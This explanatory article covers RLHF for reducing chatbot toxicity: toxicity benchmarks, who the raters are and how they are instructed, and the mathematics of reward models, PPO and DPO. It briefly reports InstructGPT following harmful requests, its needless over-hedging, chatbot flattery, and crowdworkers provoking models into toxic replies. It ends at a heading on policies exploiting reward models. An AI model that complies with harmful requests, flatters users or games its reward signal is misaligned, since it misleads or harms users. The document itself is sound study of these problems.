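# Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Reducing Toxicity, and Whose Preferences It Encodes

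## Toxic text and the idea of training it away

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. Paid raters compare several outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers then train the model to produce more outputs like those. Chatbot developers use RLHF for many purposes, including making their models less likely to insult, demean or threaten anyone. But people disagree about what is offensive, so a model trained this way learns particular people's standard.

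### Why a text predictor produces insults

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this phase, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjust it until it gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. To write, the model takes a prompt, picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure does not favour courteous continuations over abusive ones. If abuse often followed a certain kind of phrase in the training text, the model will give abuse a substantial probability after that phrase.

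The training text does contain abuse. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, examined the roughly eight million web documents on which OpenAI had trained its model GPT-2. An automatic classifier rated 4.3% of them toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive forums on the discussion site Reddit. At least 40,000 of the documents had also appeared on a single forum that Reddit had quarantined, and another 4,000 on a banned forum named WhiteRights. The 4.3% figure is not far from earlier estimates of abusive content online, cited in the same study, which range from 0.1% to 3%.

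A few per cent of toxic text in the training data is enough for a language model to produce toxic text. When Gehman and colleagues let five language models write with no prompt, each could be expected to produce at least one toxic passage within a hundred attempts. Both rude and innocuous prompts can also lead to toxic text. Some of the innocuous prompts that did so most reliably ended on an opening quotation mark or broke off inside a stock phrase such as "full of". The quotation mark probably has this effect because, on the web, it introduces whatever people say to each other, including insults. One of the five models, set to write in the style of Wikipedia, was much less toxic than the others when unprompted, but it lost most of that advantage when it had to continue other people's sentences.

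### Toxicity, offensiveness and harmlessness

In most of the research, toxicity means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text, including insults, slurs and threats. Researchers treat it as a property of the text that a classifier can detect without knowing who is reading. Offensiveness is a particular person's or group's judgement that a text insults or demeans, so it depends on who is reading. Harmlessness is the broader training goal of avoiding harm to people, and avoiding toxic language is only one part of it. For example, a model that politely explains how to track a former partner's phone is not harmless, even though its text is not toxic.

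The three can differ even in ordinary cases. Suppose one friend texts another, "You passed? No shit, well done." The swear word offends neither of them and harms nobody, but many classifiers would still score the message as toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the documentation for Detoxify, a widely used open classifier, warns that the classifier scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

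Suppose a tenant writes a polite letter asking his landlord not to let the flat upstairs to gypsies. Many Roma regard that name as a slur and would find the letter deeply offensive, while another reader might notice nothing wrong with the wording. The request is also harmful, because the tenant is asking the landlord to discriminate. Classifiers do badly on text like this, and Hartmann and colleagues report that classifiers systematically miss hate that depends on background knowledge.

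A newspaper's account of a trial may report that the defendant called a referee "a fat idiot". The reporter is not insulting anyone by repeating the phrase, though the referee may wince at seeing it in print. A model that could never reproduce the phrase would be unable to summarise the trial.

### How early studies measured toxicity

Two instruments did most of the measuring in early work: a collection of prompts and an automatic scorer.

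The collection is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues released with their study. They took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored each one for toxicity from 0 to 1, and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. The resulting 100,000 sentences contained far more toxic material than a random sample would. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about twelve words or word-pieces long, as a prompt. About 22,000 of these prompts scored as toxic on their own.

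To test a model, a researcher has it continue each prompt 25 times, and an automatic classifier scores every continuation for toxicity. Gehman and colleagues reported the highest of each prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, as a measure of the worst case. They also reported the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, that share was 88% after toxic prompts and 48% after non-toxic ones. For the other four models, including the much larger GPT-3, it was between 44% and 60% after non-toxic prompts.

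These percentages are easy to misread because they count a prompt if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's 48% would correspond to about one toxic continuation in forty. That rate is still high for a product with millions of users. In *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a later language model, Google researchers judged that even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would probably be very problematic in an application.

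Both studies used the Perspective API, a free online service that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, originally built it to help websites moderate their comment sections, and the *New York Times* contributed 16 million moderated comments to the work. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. After the service launched in 2017, its use spread well beyond comment moderation. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data, according to Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

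Jigsaw defines a toxic comment, in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". That such comments make people leave is an empirical claim, and it is doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. They also found that Jigsaw's instructions let raters label a rude comment toxic even if it seemed unlikely to make anyone leave, so the labels behind the score do not quite match the published definition.

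The score predicts how readers would react to a comment, not how severe the comment is. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, explains that a score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" would indicate that eight in ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. The model learns to make these predictions from human ratings. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, between three and ten raters judged most comments in one dataset that Jigsaw published, and if seven in ten called a comment toxic, a model trained on the data might predict a likelihood of 70%. The 2022 production model learned from 38 million records labelled by human annotators, according to *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022).

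Researchers disagree about whether the score can be taken literally. Gehman and colleagues treated it as a true probability because Jigsaw had adjusted the raw output to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw made the adjustment on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real forum. The score could be accurate for that dataset and still be far too high for a forum where toxic comments are rare. If a comment has a four-in-five chance of being toxic in the balanced dataset, the same evidence would imply a chance of roughly one in thirteen in a forum where only one comment in fifty is toxic. The score can still rank texts from milder to worse, but it seems unsafe to read it as a count of offended readers.

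The tool was serviceable as a rough guide. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged a hundred web documents and a hundred GPT-2 outputs by hand, and agreed with the tool on 88% of the documents and 80% of the outputs. But its errors followed a pattern. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, and Hartmann and colleagues collect later evidence that the tool over-flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. One insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi.

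The scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts collection in February 2023. The number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from about 22,000 to under 12,000, although the text was unchanged. The score for a harmless fragment about an Indonesian football club had dropped from 0.87 to 0.01. Much of the change therefore looks like the correction of old mistakes, but toxicity figures from different years are not comparable unless someone has rescored the older text.

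That remedy will be unavailable after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the service's last day. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool, citing reduced demand for a standalone toxicity scorer. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that researchers will still have a fixed point of comparison after the shutdown.

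### From filters to human preferences

Before RLHF, developers tried to remove toxicity by filtering the training data, blocking words, or using a second model to steer the first as it wrote. Gehman and colleagues tested versions of all three on GPT-2, which on its own produced toxic text at least once for 48% of non-toxic prompts. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered that figure only to 43%, while further training on non-toxic documents lowered it to 23%. Steering, in which a toxicity classifier adjusted GPT-2's internal state at each step, lowered it to 17% but took 14 seconds per text, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2 alone. The researchers also generated only ten texts per prompt when testing steering, which gave it fewer chances to produce toxic text.

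All of these remedies require somebody to decide in advance which words or documents count as toxic, and then apply that decision with little regard to context. Mistakes carry over into the model. If a filter over-flags African-American English, for example, it removes text in that dialect from the training data, and Hartmann and colleagues argue that the resulting models are worse at understanding its speakers. An evaluation that uses the same classifier cannot detect the loss. These remedies also do not teach a model what a good answer looks like. A model that gave the same harmless reply to every prompt would get an excellent toxicity score. Human preferences were attractive as a training signal because a person who reads a prompt and two replies can take the context into account and choose the better reply without having to define toxicity.

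RLHF turns such choices into training in three steps. First, raters compare two or more replies to the same prompt and record which is better. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any reply a single number predicting how raters would rank it. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable, while a penalty limits how far the language model moves from its earlier behaviour. Suppose a user asks for help answering a rude customer, and raters consistently prefer a firm, civil draft to one that returns the insult. The reward model will tend to give low scores to drafts that return insults, including ones no rater has seen, and the language model will write fewer of them.

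Through that extrapolation, a limited number of judgements shapes every later conversation. Which raters a company hires affects what the model learns, because raters often disagree. In one survey of online comments, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, which was already a serious gap for a tool that sorted comments. The gap matters more with RLHF, where the judgements go into the model that does the writing.

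## Who the raters are and what they are told

Unlike Jigsaw, OpenAI published a detailed account of the people who helped train one of its early RLHF models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which carries out written requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote sample answers, which OpenAI used for a first round of training, and then compared the model's replies.

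### How OpenAI chose its raters

OpenAI's researchers wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, so they gave candidates a four-part screening test. First, candidates marked which prompts and replies in a test set were sensitive, meaning that they could arouse strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, sexual, violent or political. The researchers measured how often these labels agreed with their own. Second, candidates ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. Third, candidates wrote answers to a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech, a question OpenAI asked because it could not legally hire contractors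 by demographic group.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own labels and rankings, and a grade of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The cutoffs were soft, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the final choice was subjective. Three of the four parts measured candidates against the researchers' own judgement. A candidate who flagged a remark that the researchers thought innocent would lose marks, whether she had misread the task or recognised an insult they had missed. The question about cultural groups may have offset this a little, but it relied on candidates to judge their own knowledge.

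Nineteen raters, about half the team, answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% (four people) were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and seven other countries accounted for 5% (one person) each. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or older, and roughly nine in ten had a university degree. Ten of the nineteen described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, although only four were Filipino. The published list of ethnicities has no South Asian category, so the Bangladeshi raters probably chose the nearest one. The survey is enough to show that the pool was young, educated and international, but it is too small and coarse to show how any particular group judged offensive text.

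When two of these raters judged the same comparison, they agreed 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. Ouyang and colleagues consider this quite high for a complex task, and researchers on an earlier project about summaries had agreed with one another at nearly the same rate. Agreement would be about this high if every rater took the common view five times in six. The figure covers requests of every kind, including stories, summaries and brainstorming. Raters marked only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model as containing sensitive content, so agreement about insults in particular could have been much higher or lower.

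OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and kept their judgements out of the training data. These held-out raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened raters did. The screening selected people who agreed with the researchers, but apparently did not make raters more consistent with each other.

The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the remaining group. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by raters in the remaining group, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training groups. This suggests that replacing some raters with others from the same vendors would change the model only a little. It is weaker evidence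 about raters recruited elsewhere or given different instructions, because the experiment included no such raters.

To save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. A rater ranked between four and nine replies to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one person's judgement of one prompt could enter the data as 36 comparisons with no second opinion. Ouyang and colleagues concede that having several people judge each example would have helped them find cases where raters disagree and a single model is unlikely to suit everyone.

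### What OpenAI told them

The researchers kept the team small so they could work closely with it. They trained the raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task, answered questions in a shared chat room, and revised the instructions as the project went on.

The most consequential instruction was about which qualities to put first. When raters compared replies for training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague's weight, and one reply supplies it while the other politely declines. A rater following the training instructions should normally prefer the joke. A few months later, under the evaluation instructions, she should normally prefer the refusal, even if her own opinion of the joke hasn't changed.

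Ouyang and colleagues say they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but prioritizing these in training would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. They expected this to be difficult because risks differ between applications and a model might also learn to refuse innocent requests, and they left the problem for later work. As a result, InstructGPT followed most harmful instructions, and it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to.

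The evaluation instructions defined harm as physical, psychological or social damage to people, or damage to property, institutions or the environment. Replies were to be kind and respectful, without abusive or threatening language or the denigration of particular groups. A rater could still favour a slightly less harmless reply if it was much more helpful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested asking "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant". This test suits a reply to a complaint, but it is less useful when a novelist wants dialogue for a racist character.

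OpenAI also changed its questions about each reply. Early in the project, raters marked whether a reply was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped this because it required too much speculation about how somebody might use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the reply contained violent content, denigrated a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. Narrower questions are easier to answer consistently, but whoever writes them has already decided part of what counts as harmful. "Protected class", for example, is a term from American discrimination law, and most of the raters who answered the survey were not American.

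To evaluate the toxicity of its finished models, OpenAI had raters read continuations of sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and score each one from 0 to 2. These scores were not used in training. A score of 0 meant that the text was not at all toxic, and 2 meant that it was unambiguously toxic. A score of 1 covered text that was slightly toxic or "could be considered toxic by some people". It therefore combined mild rudeness that everybody notices with text that most people find harmless but a few find deeply insulting.

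A rater who does not recognise the slur in the tenant's letter about gypsies will probably give the letter a 0. A rater who does recognise it has to decide whether the Roma count only as "some people", which would make the score 1, or whether a slur is unambiguously toxic whoever recognises it, which would make it 2. The scale includes no rule for making that decision, and readers cannot tell from the average score how the rater made it.

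Instructions can also affect a model in unintended ways. OpenAI asked raters to reward replies that acknowledged the limits of knowledge, and the researchers suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. When they asked it what would happen if someone fired a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately.

### Whom the model was aligned to

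Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned InstructGPT first of all to the preferences of their raters, who were paid workers following instructions. They also aligned it to their own preferences and, through their role as researchers there, to OpenAI's, because they wrote the instructions and ruled on difficult cases. They avoid the usual answer that the model is aligned to "human values".

Customers had a less direct influence. Most of the prompts came from people who had tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website. They did not choose between the replies, but their requests determined which situations the raters judged. If hardly any customers asked about Roma tenants, the reward model would have had little chance to learn how such a conversation should go. The raters could not see what a customer intended to do with a reply.

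The customers were also unrepresentative of the people who use language models, let alone of everyone affected by them. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, which biased it towards people they knew. More than 96% of the training data was in English.

The researchers' influence was probably the most pervasive of these. They selected raters who agreed with them, told those raters what to prioritise and answered their questions. It is uncertain how much this changed the finished model, and Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the data. They do not claim that they, their raters or their customers were the right people to set the standard. They also consider it impossible to train one model that suits everyone's preferences, and suggest that raters from a minority group might deserve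 more weight when a text affects that group.

### Anthropic's looser approach

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave its raters more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they did not want to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit.

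The crowdworkers held written conversations with a language model, which offered two replies at each turn. The worker chose one, and the conversation continued from it. In conversations about ordinary tasks, workers chose the more helpful and honest reply. In conversations meant to teach harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into using toxic language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and then chose the more harmful reply, so the conversation tended to get worse at every turn. Choosing the more harmful reply was useful for exploring bad behaviour, but Bai and colleagues came to believe that it had made training harder, and they advised others to have raters choose the better reply.

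Anthropic collected about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Workers also indicated how strongly they preferred the reply they chose, and the researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preference. That probably removed a lot of noise, but it also removed cases in which raters could hardly decide which reply was worse, and those cases might have shown where the idea of harm was unclear.

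Workers' freedom to decide what counted as harmful had limits. The task description asked them to make the assistant say obnoxious, offensive and harmful things, which suggests what harm looks like. The researchers discussed difficult cases with a selected group of workers on Slack, and at one stage suggested that this group treat factual errors about important matters as harmful. A worker might therefore have judged a reply more harmful because it contained a slur, advice for a burglar or a confident mistake about medicine. Someone interested only in toxicity cannot assume that every comparison is about offensive language.

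Anthropic recruited most of its workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and restricted recruitment there to people in the United States. The researchers identified roughly 20 people who had together produced about 80% of the data, and judged them mainly on the sophistication and variety of their conversations. They did not select workers by agreement. Bai and colleagues hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. But if 20 people supply most of the judgements, one prolific worker's idea of harm can strongly influence the data.

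The pool was also much less international than OpenAI's. Of 115 general workers who answered a survey, 82% were white and one was Hispanic. In the selected group, 19 of 28 were white, one was Black and one was Hispanic. Anthropic let raters judge harm by their own intuitions, so the composition of the pool arguably mattered more there than at OpenAI.

Bai and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, and call this poor. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons that mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, so it does not measure disagreement over harm alone. The researchers also suspected that the sample was unusually difficult, because their reward model did worse on it than on the full test set. The figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among raters. OpenAI's 75% cutoff is a closer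 match because it also concerned agreement with researchers. The tasks differed, but that cutoff would probably have excluded many raters from a pool that averaged 63%.

This might not have improved the data. Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review each other's conversations, and found that those who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. Selecting for agreement could therefore favour people who stick to easy subjects. But a company that never checks agreement will find it harder to detect raters who are careless or have misunderstood the task. Which approach is better depends on why raters disagree, which neither company's agreement figures show.

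### Rating work in 2026

Rating has since become a sizable business. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert describes how developers buy comparisons from specialised data companies. His example is a fairly small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Buyer and vendor first agree on long instructions that cover priorities and unusual cases. They use the early batches to correct misunderstandings, and the buyer expects to throw out a larger share of these than of later ones.

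Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. He reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. His example of published rating instructions is still the set OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT. Many teams also replace human raters with language models, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and machine judgements in the latest models is unknown. Even a complete survey of the human raters for those models would identify only some sources of the preferences.

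*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media based on leaked documents, reported in September that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to review replies to real ChatGPT prompts. A reviewer reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several replies. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. InstructGPT's raters used the same scale for overall quality.

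These reviewers work on quality and tone. Under one guide that Cox saw, replies should be helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm", and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter its users less. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* reports that a reply may mention finding information but may not claim to speak "as a chef". OpenAI tells reviewers to escalate anything that raises a safety concern. The report is therefore good evidence that human judgement still shapes a leading chatbot, but weak evidence about how OpenAI teaches its current models what is offensive.

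Some conditions resemble those of 2022. According to Tom's Hardware, one reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, and put the pay at more than $50 an hour. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports in *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT* that the company Mercor organises the work through a recruiting firm, Crossing Hurdles. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review, and The Insider adds that this applies only to users who have allowed Anthropic to use their conversations to improve its models.

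Unlike InstructGPT's raters, Project Lily's reviewers sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier conversations with ChatGPT, which can include where the user lives. This context could help them tell friendly banter from an insult. It also means that a stranger may be reading private information, and OpenAI acknowledges that its filter for removing personal details can miss some.

### Inferring a rater's rules

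Asking raters to explain every judgement is expensive, and people often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasoning. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), from Apple and Harvard, tried to learn why raters disagree by inferring each rater's rules from the labels alone. They distinguish three causes of disagreement: raters may misunderstand the task, the written policy may be ambiguous, or raters may hold different values.

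To study human raters, the researchers used a public dataset of 350 conversations between people and a chatbot, in which 123 raters had each judged whether the chatbot's replies were safe. Language models listed features that might matter, such as a false claim or a follow-up question by the chatbot, and marked which ones appeared in each conversation. For each rater, the researchers then fitted a short set of rules, each a combination of features that led the rater to call a conversation unsafe. They fitted another set to labels from safety experts and compared it with the raters' rules.

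Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot, but some called a conversation unsafe when the user was abusive, even if the chatbot had replied safely. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without rejecting a harmful remark, or when it asked a friendly question that invited the user to continue. The experts considered such replies safe. Oesterling and colleagues treat the first pattern as a misunderstanding and the other two as signs of an ambiguous policy, since raters could reasonably think a chatbot should challenge a harmful remark.

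The researchers also compared the majority judgements of different demographic groups. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Most groups also had rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the majority of all raters considered safe.

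The inferred rules are best treated as hypotheses. The main accuracy figure, more than 80%, comes from tests in which language models did the labelling, and 350 conversations is a small sample for reconstructing a person's standard. The researchers do not claim that age or education caused the differences they found.

They also concede that ambiguity can be hard to separate from differences in values. For instance, a policy against "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a chatbot may quote an insult for educational purposes. The developer can add a sentence to clarify this, but must first decide whether the quotation's value outweighs the discomfort of the people it insults. Raters will then agree more often whichever way the developer decides, so higher agreement would not show that they had come to share the developer's view.

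## How comparisons become a penalty on toxic text

Training uses only the raters' choices between replies, not their reasons. Thousands of these choices shape the scores of a reward model, and those scores then shape the language model's probabilities. Any penalty on toxic text comes from the choices, because the procedure contains no definition of an insult or list of forbidden words.

### Turning choices into scores

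Take again the user who wants help answering a rude customer, and suppose a language model has written two drafts, one civil and one insulting. Developers need to turn raters' choices between such drafts into a score for each draft. They usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of a rater preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player will win. In symbols:

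P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

r(A) is the score of reply A, and the function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. If the civil draft scores 1.2 and the insulting one −0.8, the gap is 2.0, and the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the civil draft is 88%. By Bai and colleagues' conversion, this equals an advantage of about 350 rating points in chess.

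The scores come from a modified language model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took a version of GPT-3 that had already learned from raters' sample answers, removed the layer that produces next-word probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. It used a version with 6 billion parameters, because training a reward model with 175 billion could be unstable. For each recorded comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

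loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. In the example, it is 0.13 if the rater chose the civil draft and 2.13 if the rater chose the insult. Each comparison raises the chosen draft's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the predicted probability of that choice. That strength is 0.12 when a rater chooses the civil draft and 0.88 when a rater chooses the insult. These opposing changes balance when the predicted probability matches the share of raters who prefer each draft. If 88% of raters would choose the civil draft, the gap between the scores settles at 2.0.

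The loss depends only on the gap between two replies' scores, so the scores are relative. Adding 5 to the score of every reply to a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged, so neither −0.8 nor zero marks a fixed level of toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the raters' sample answers averaged zero. A high score doesn't show that a reply is good, because, as Lambert points out, the chosen reply is often just better than the alternatives. For example, a sarcastic reply can win because the other one contains a slur.

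The scores also carry little information about severity. Bai and colleagues gave every comparison they kept the same weight, however strong the rater's preference, so the gap between two scores depends only on how consistently raters choose one reply over the other. Suppose 98% of raters prefer a draft without a spelling mistake to the same draft with one, while 88% prefer a civil draft to an insulting one. The spelling mistake would lower the score by about 4 and the insult by about 2.

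### Why the raters' ranking matters so much

Nothing in the formula refers to toxicity. If raters consistently chose insults, the same loss would give insults high scores. For Anthropic's harmlessness data, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two replies, so the researchers had to treat the other reply as the better one. Without that reversal, the 44,000 comparisons would have trained a reward model to favour harmful replies.

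The reward model therefore penalizes toxic text only to the extent that raters reliably ranked it lower. If they split evenly over a remark, the gap in scores is zero and the remark carries no penalty. OpenAI's instruction to put helpfulness first worked against such a penalty. Raters who followed it would prefer the cruel joke about a colleague to a polite refusal, and the reward model would correctly learn to score the joke higher.

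The reward model also has to judge replies that no rater has seen, and it can do this badly if it memorises its training data. In a ranking of nine replies, each reply appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all their rankings together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each ranking in a single step.

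Bai and colleagues checked whether their reward models' predictions matched raters' choices, for example whether raters chose the higher-scoring reply 88% of the time when the gap was 2. The predictions matched very closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that the higher-scoring reply won somewhat more often than predicted. Accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, partly because good replies are harder to tell apart and partly because the data contained fewer of them. This drop in accuracy matters because the next stage of training pushes the language model towards high-scoring replies.

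### Turning scores into behaviour

In the final stage, the language model becomes the policy, a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Raters take no part at this stage, and InstructGPT was trained here on about 31,000 customer prompts with no human judgements attached.

The policy is not free to pursue the score at any cost. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, called the reference model, and deduct a penalty as the policy's probabilities move away from it. The quantity to maximise is the average, over the policy's own replies, of

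r(reply) − β × log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply))

where π is the probability under the policy and π_ref the probability under the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. Without this KL penalty, the best policy would give the highest-scoring reply to each prompt every time, even if the high score was a mistake. OpenAI added the penalty to reduce that danger.

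The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form. For a given prompt, multiply each reply's old probability by exp(r/β), add up the results for all replies and call the total Z. Then define a new set of probabilities:

π*(reply) = π_ref(reply) × exp(r(reply)/β) / Z

The objective equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. The first term depends only on the scores and the reference model, so changing the policy does not affect it. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The objective is therefore highest when the policy equals π*.

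Suppose the civil and insulting drafts are the only possible replies, and the reference model writes the insulting one 10% of the time. With β = 1, multiplying the civil draft's probability of 0.9 by e^1.2 gives 2.99, and multiplying the insulting draft's 0.1 by e^−0.8 gives 0.045. Dividing each result by their total lowers the insulting draft's probability to about 1.5%. With β = 0.5, which weakens the penalty for departing from the reference model, it falls to about 0.2%.

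The insult never disappears completely, because multiplying a positive probability by a positive number cannot give zero. Removing it entirely would also lower the objective. With β = 1, the ideal policy has an average score of 1.17 and a penalty of 0.06, for a total of 1.11. A policy that never insulted anyone would have an average score of 1.20 but a penalty of 0.105, for a slightly lower total. At an insult rate of 0.2%, a million such requests would still produce about 2,000 insults.

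The insult's final probability also depends on its starting probability. If the customer's message were so provocative that the reference model replied with the insult half the time, the same scores and β = 1 would reduce that probability only to 12%. A model can therefore become much less toxic in ordinary conversation and still produce insults fairly often when provoked.

The objective is an average, so slightly better replies to ordinary requests can also offset an occasional vicious one. Bai and colleagues concede that their only good reason for using the reward model's score directly as the reward was that earlier researchers had done so. They expected that a heavier penalty on bad behaviour might improve the model's worst replies.

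Real training does not reach the ideal policy. Bai and colleagues set β at only 0.001, for which the formula would multiply the odds of the insult by e^−2000, nearly eliminating it. The policy moved far less than that in practice. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, and the researchers suspected that it was unnecessary. The length of training probably limited the policy's movement more than the penalty did. For much of the training, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the improvement required about four times the divergence.

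### A shortcut without a reward model

PPO is laborious, since the policy has to write new replies throughout training and a second large model has to score them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, avoids both by training the policy on the recorded comparisons. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy and solves it for the score:

r(reply) = β log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply)) + β log Z

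Computing Z would require adding up every possible reply, which is hopeless in practice. But Z is the same for all replies to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss, which Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, state in an equivalent form:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

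In effect, the policy serves as its own reward model. A reply's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability when training began. In the two-draft example with β = 1, both logarithms start at zero, so the predicted preference for the civil draft is 50%. Once the insult's probability has fallen from 10% to 1.5%, the civil draft's logarithm is 0.09 and the insult's is −1.91. The gap of 2.0 gives a predicted preference of 88%. If 88% of raters prefer the civil draft, DPO will settle at these probabilities, the same ones the two-stage method would reach.

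This equivalence holds only if raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the comparisons cover the relevant replies, and training reaches the best solution. With real data, a best solution may not exist. If every recorded choice favours the civil draft, widening the gap between the two drafts always lowers the loss further, so the insult's probability keeps shrinking until the developers stop training.

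DPO also learns only from replies already in the data, while PPO trains on new replies sampled from the policy. Since the DPO loss depends on a difference between the two drafts, training can reduce it by making both less likely, as long as the insult's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability then goes to replies that nobody has compared, which may be better or worse.

### When the policy exploits the reward model

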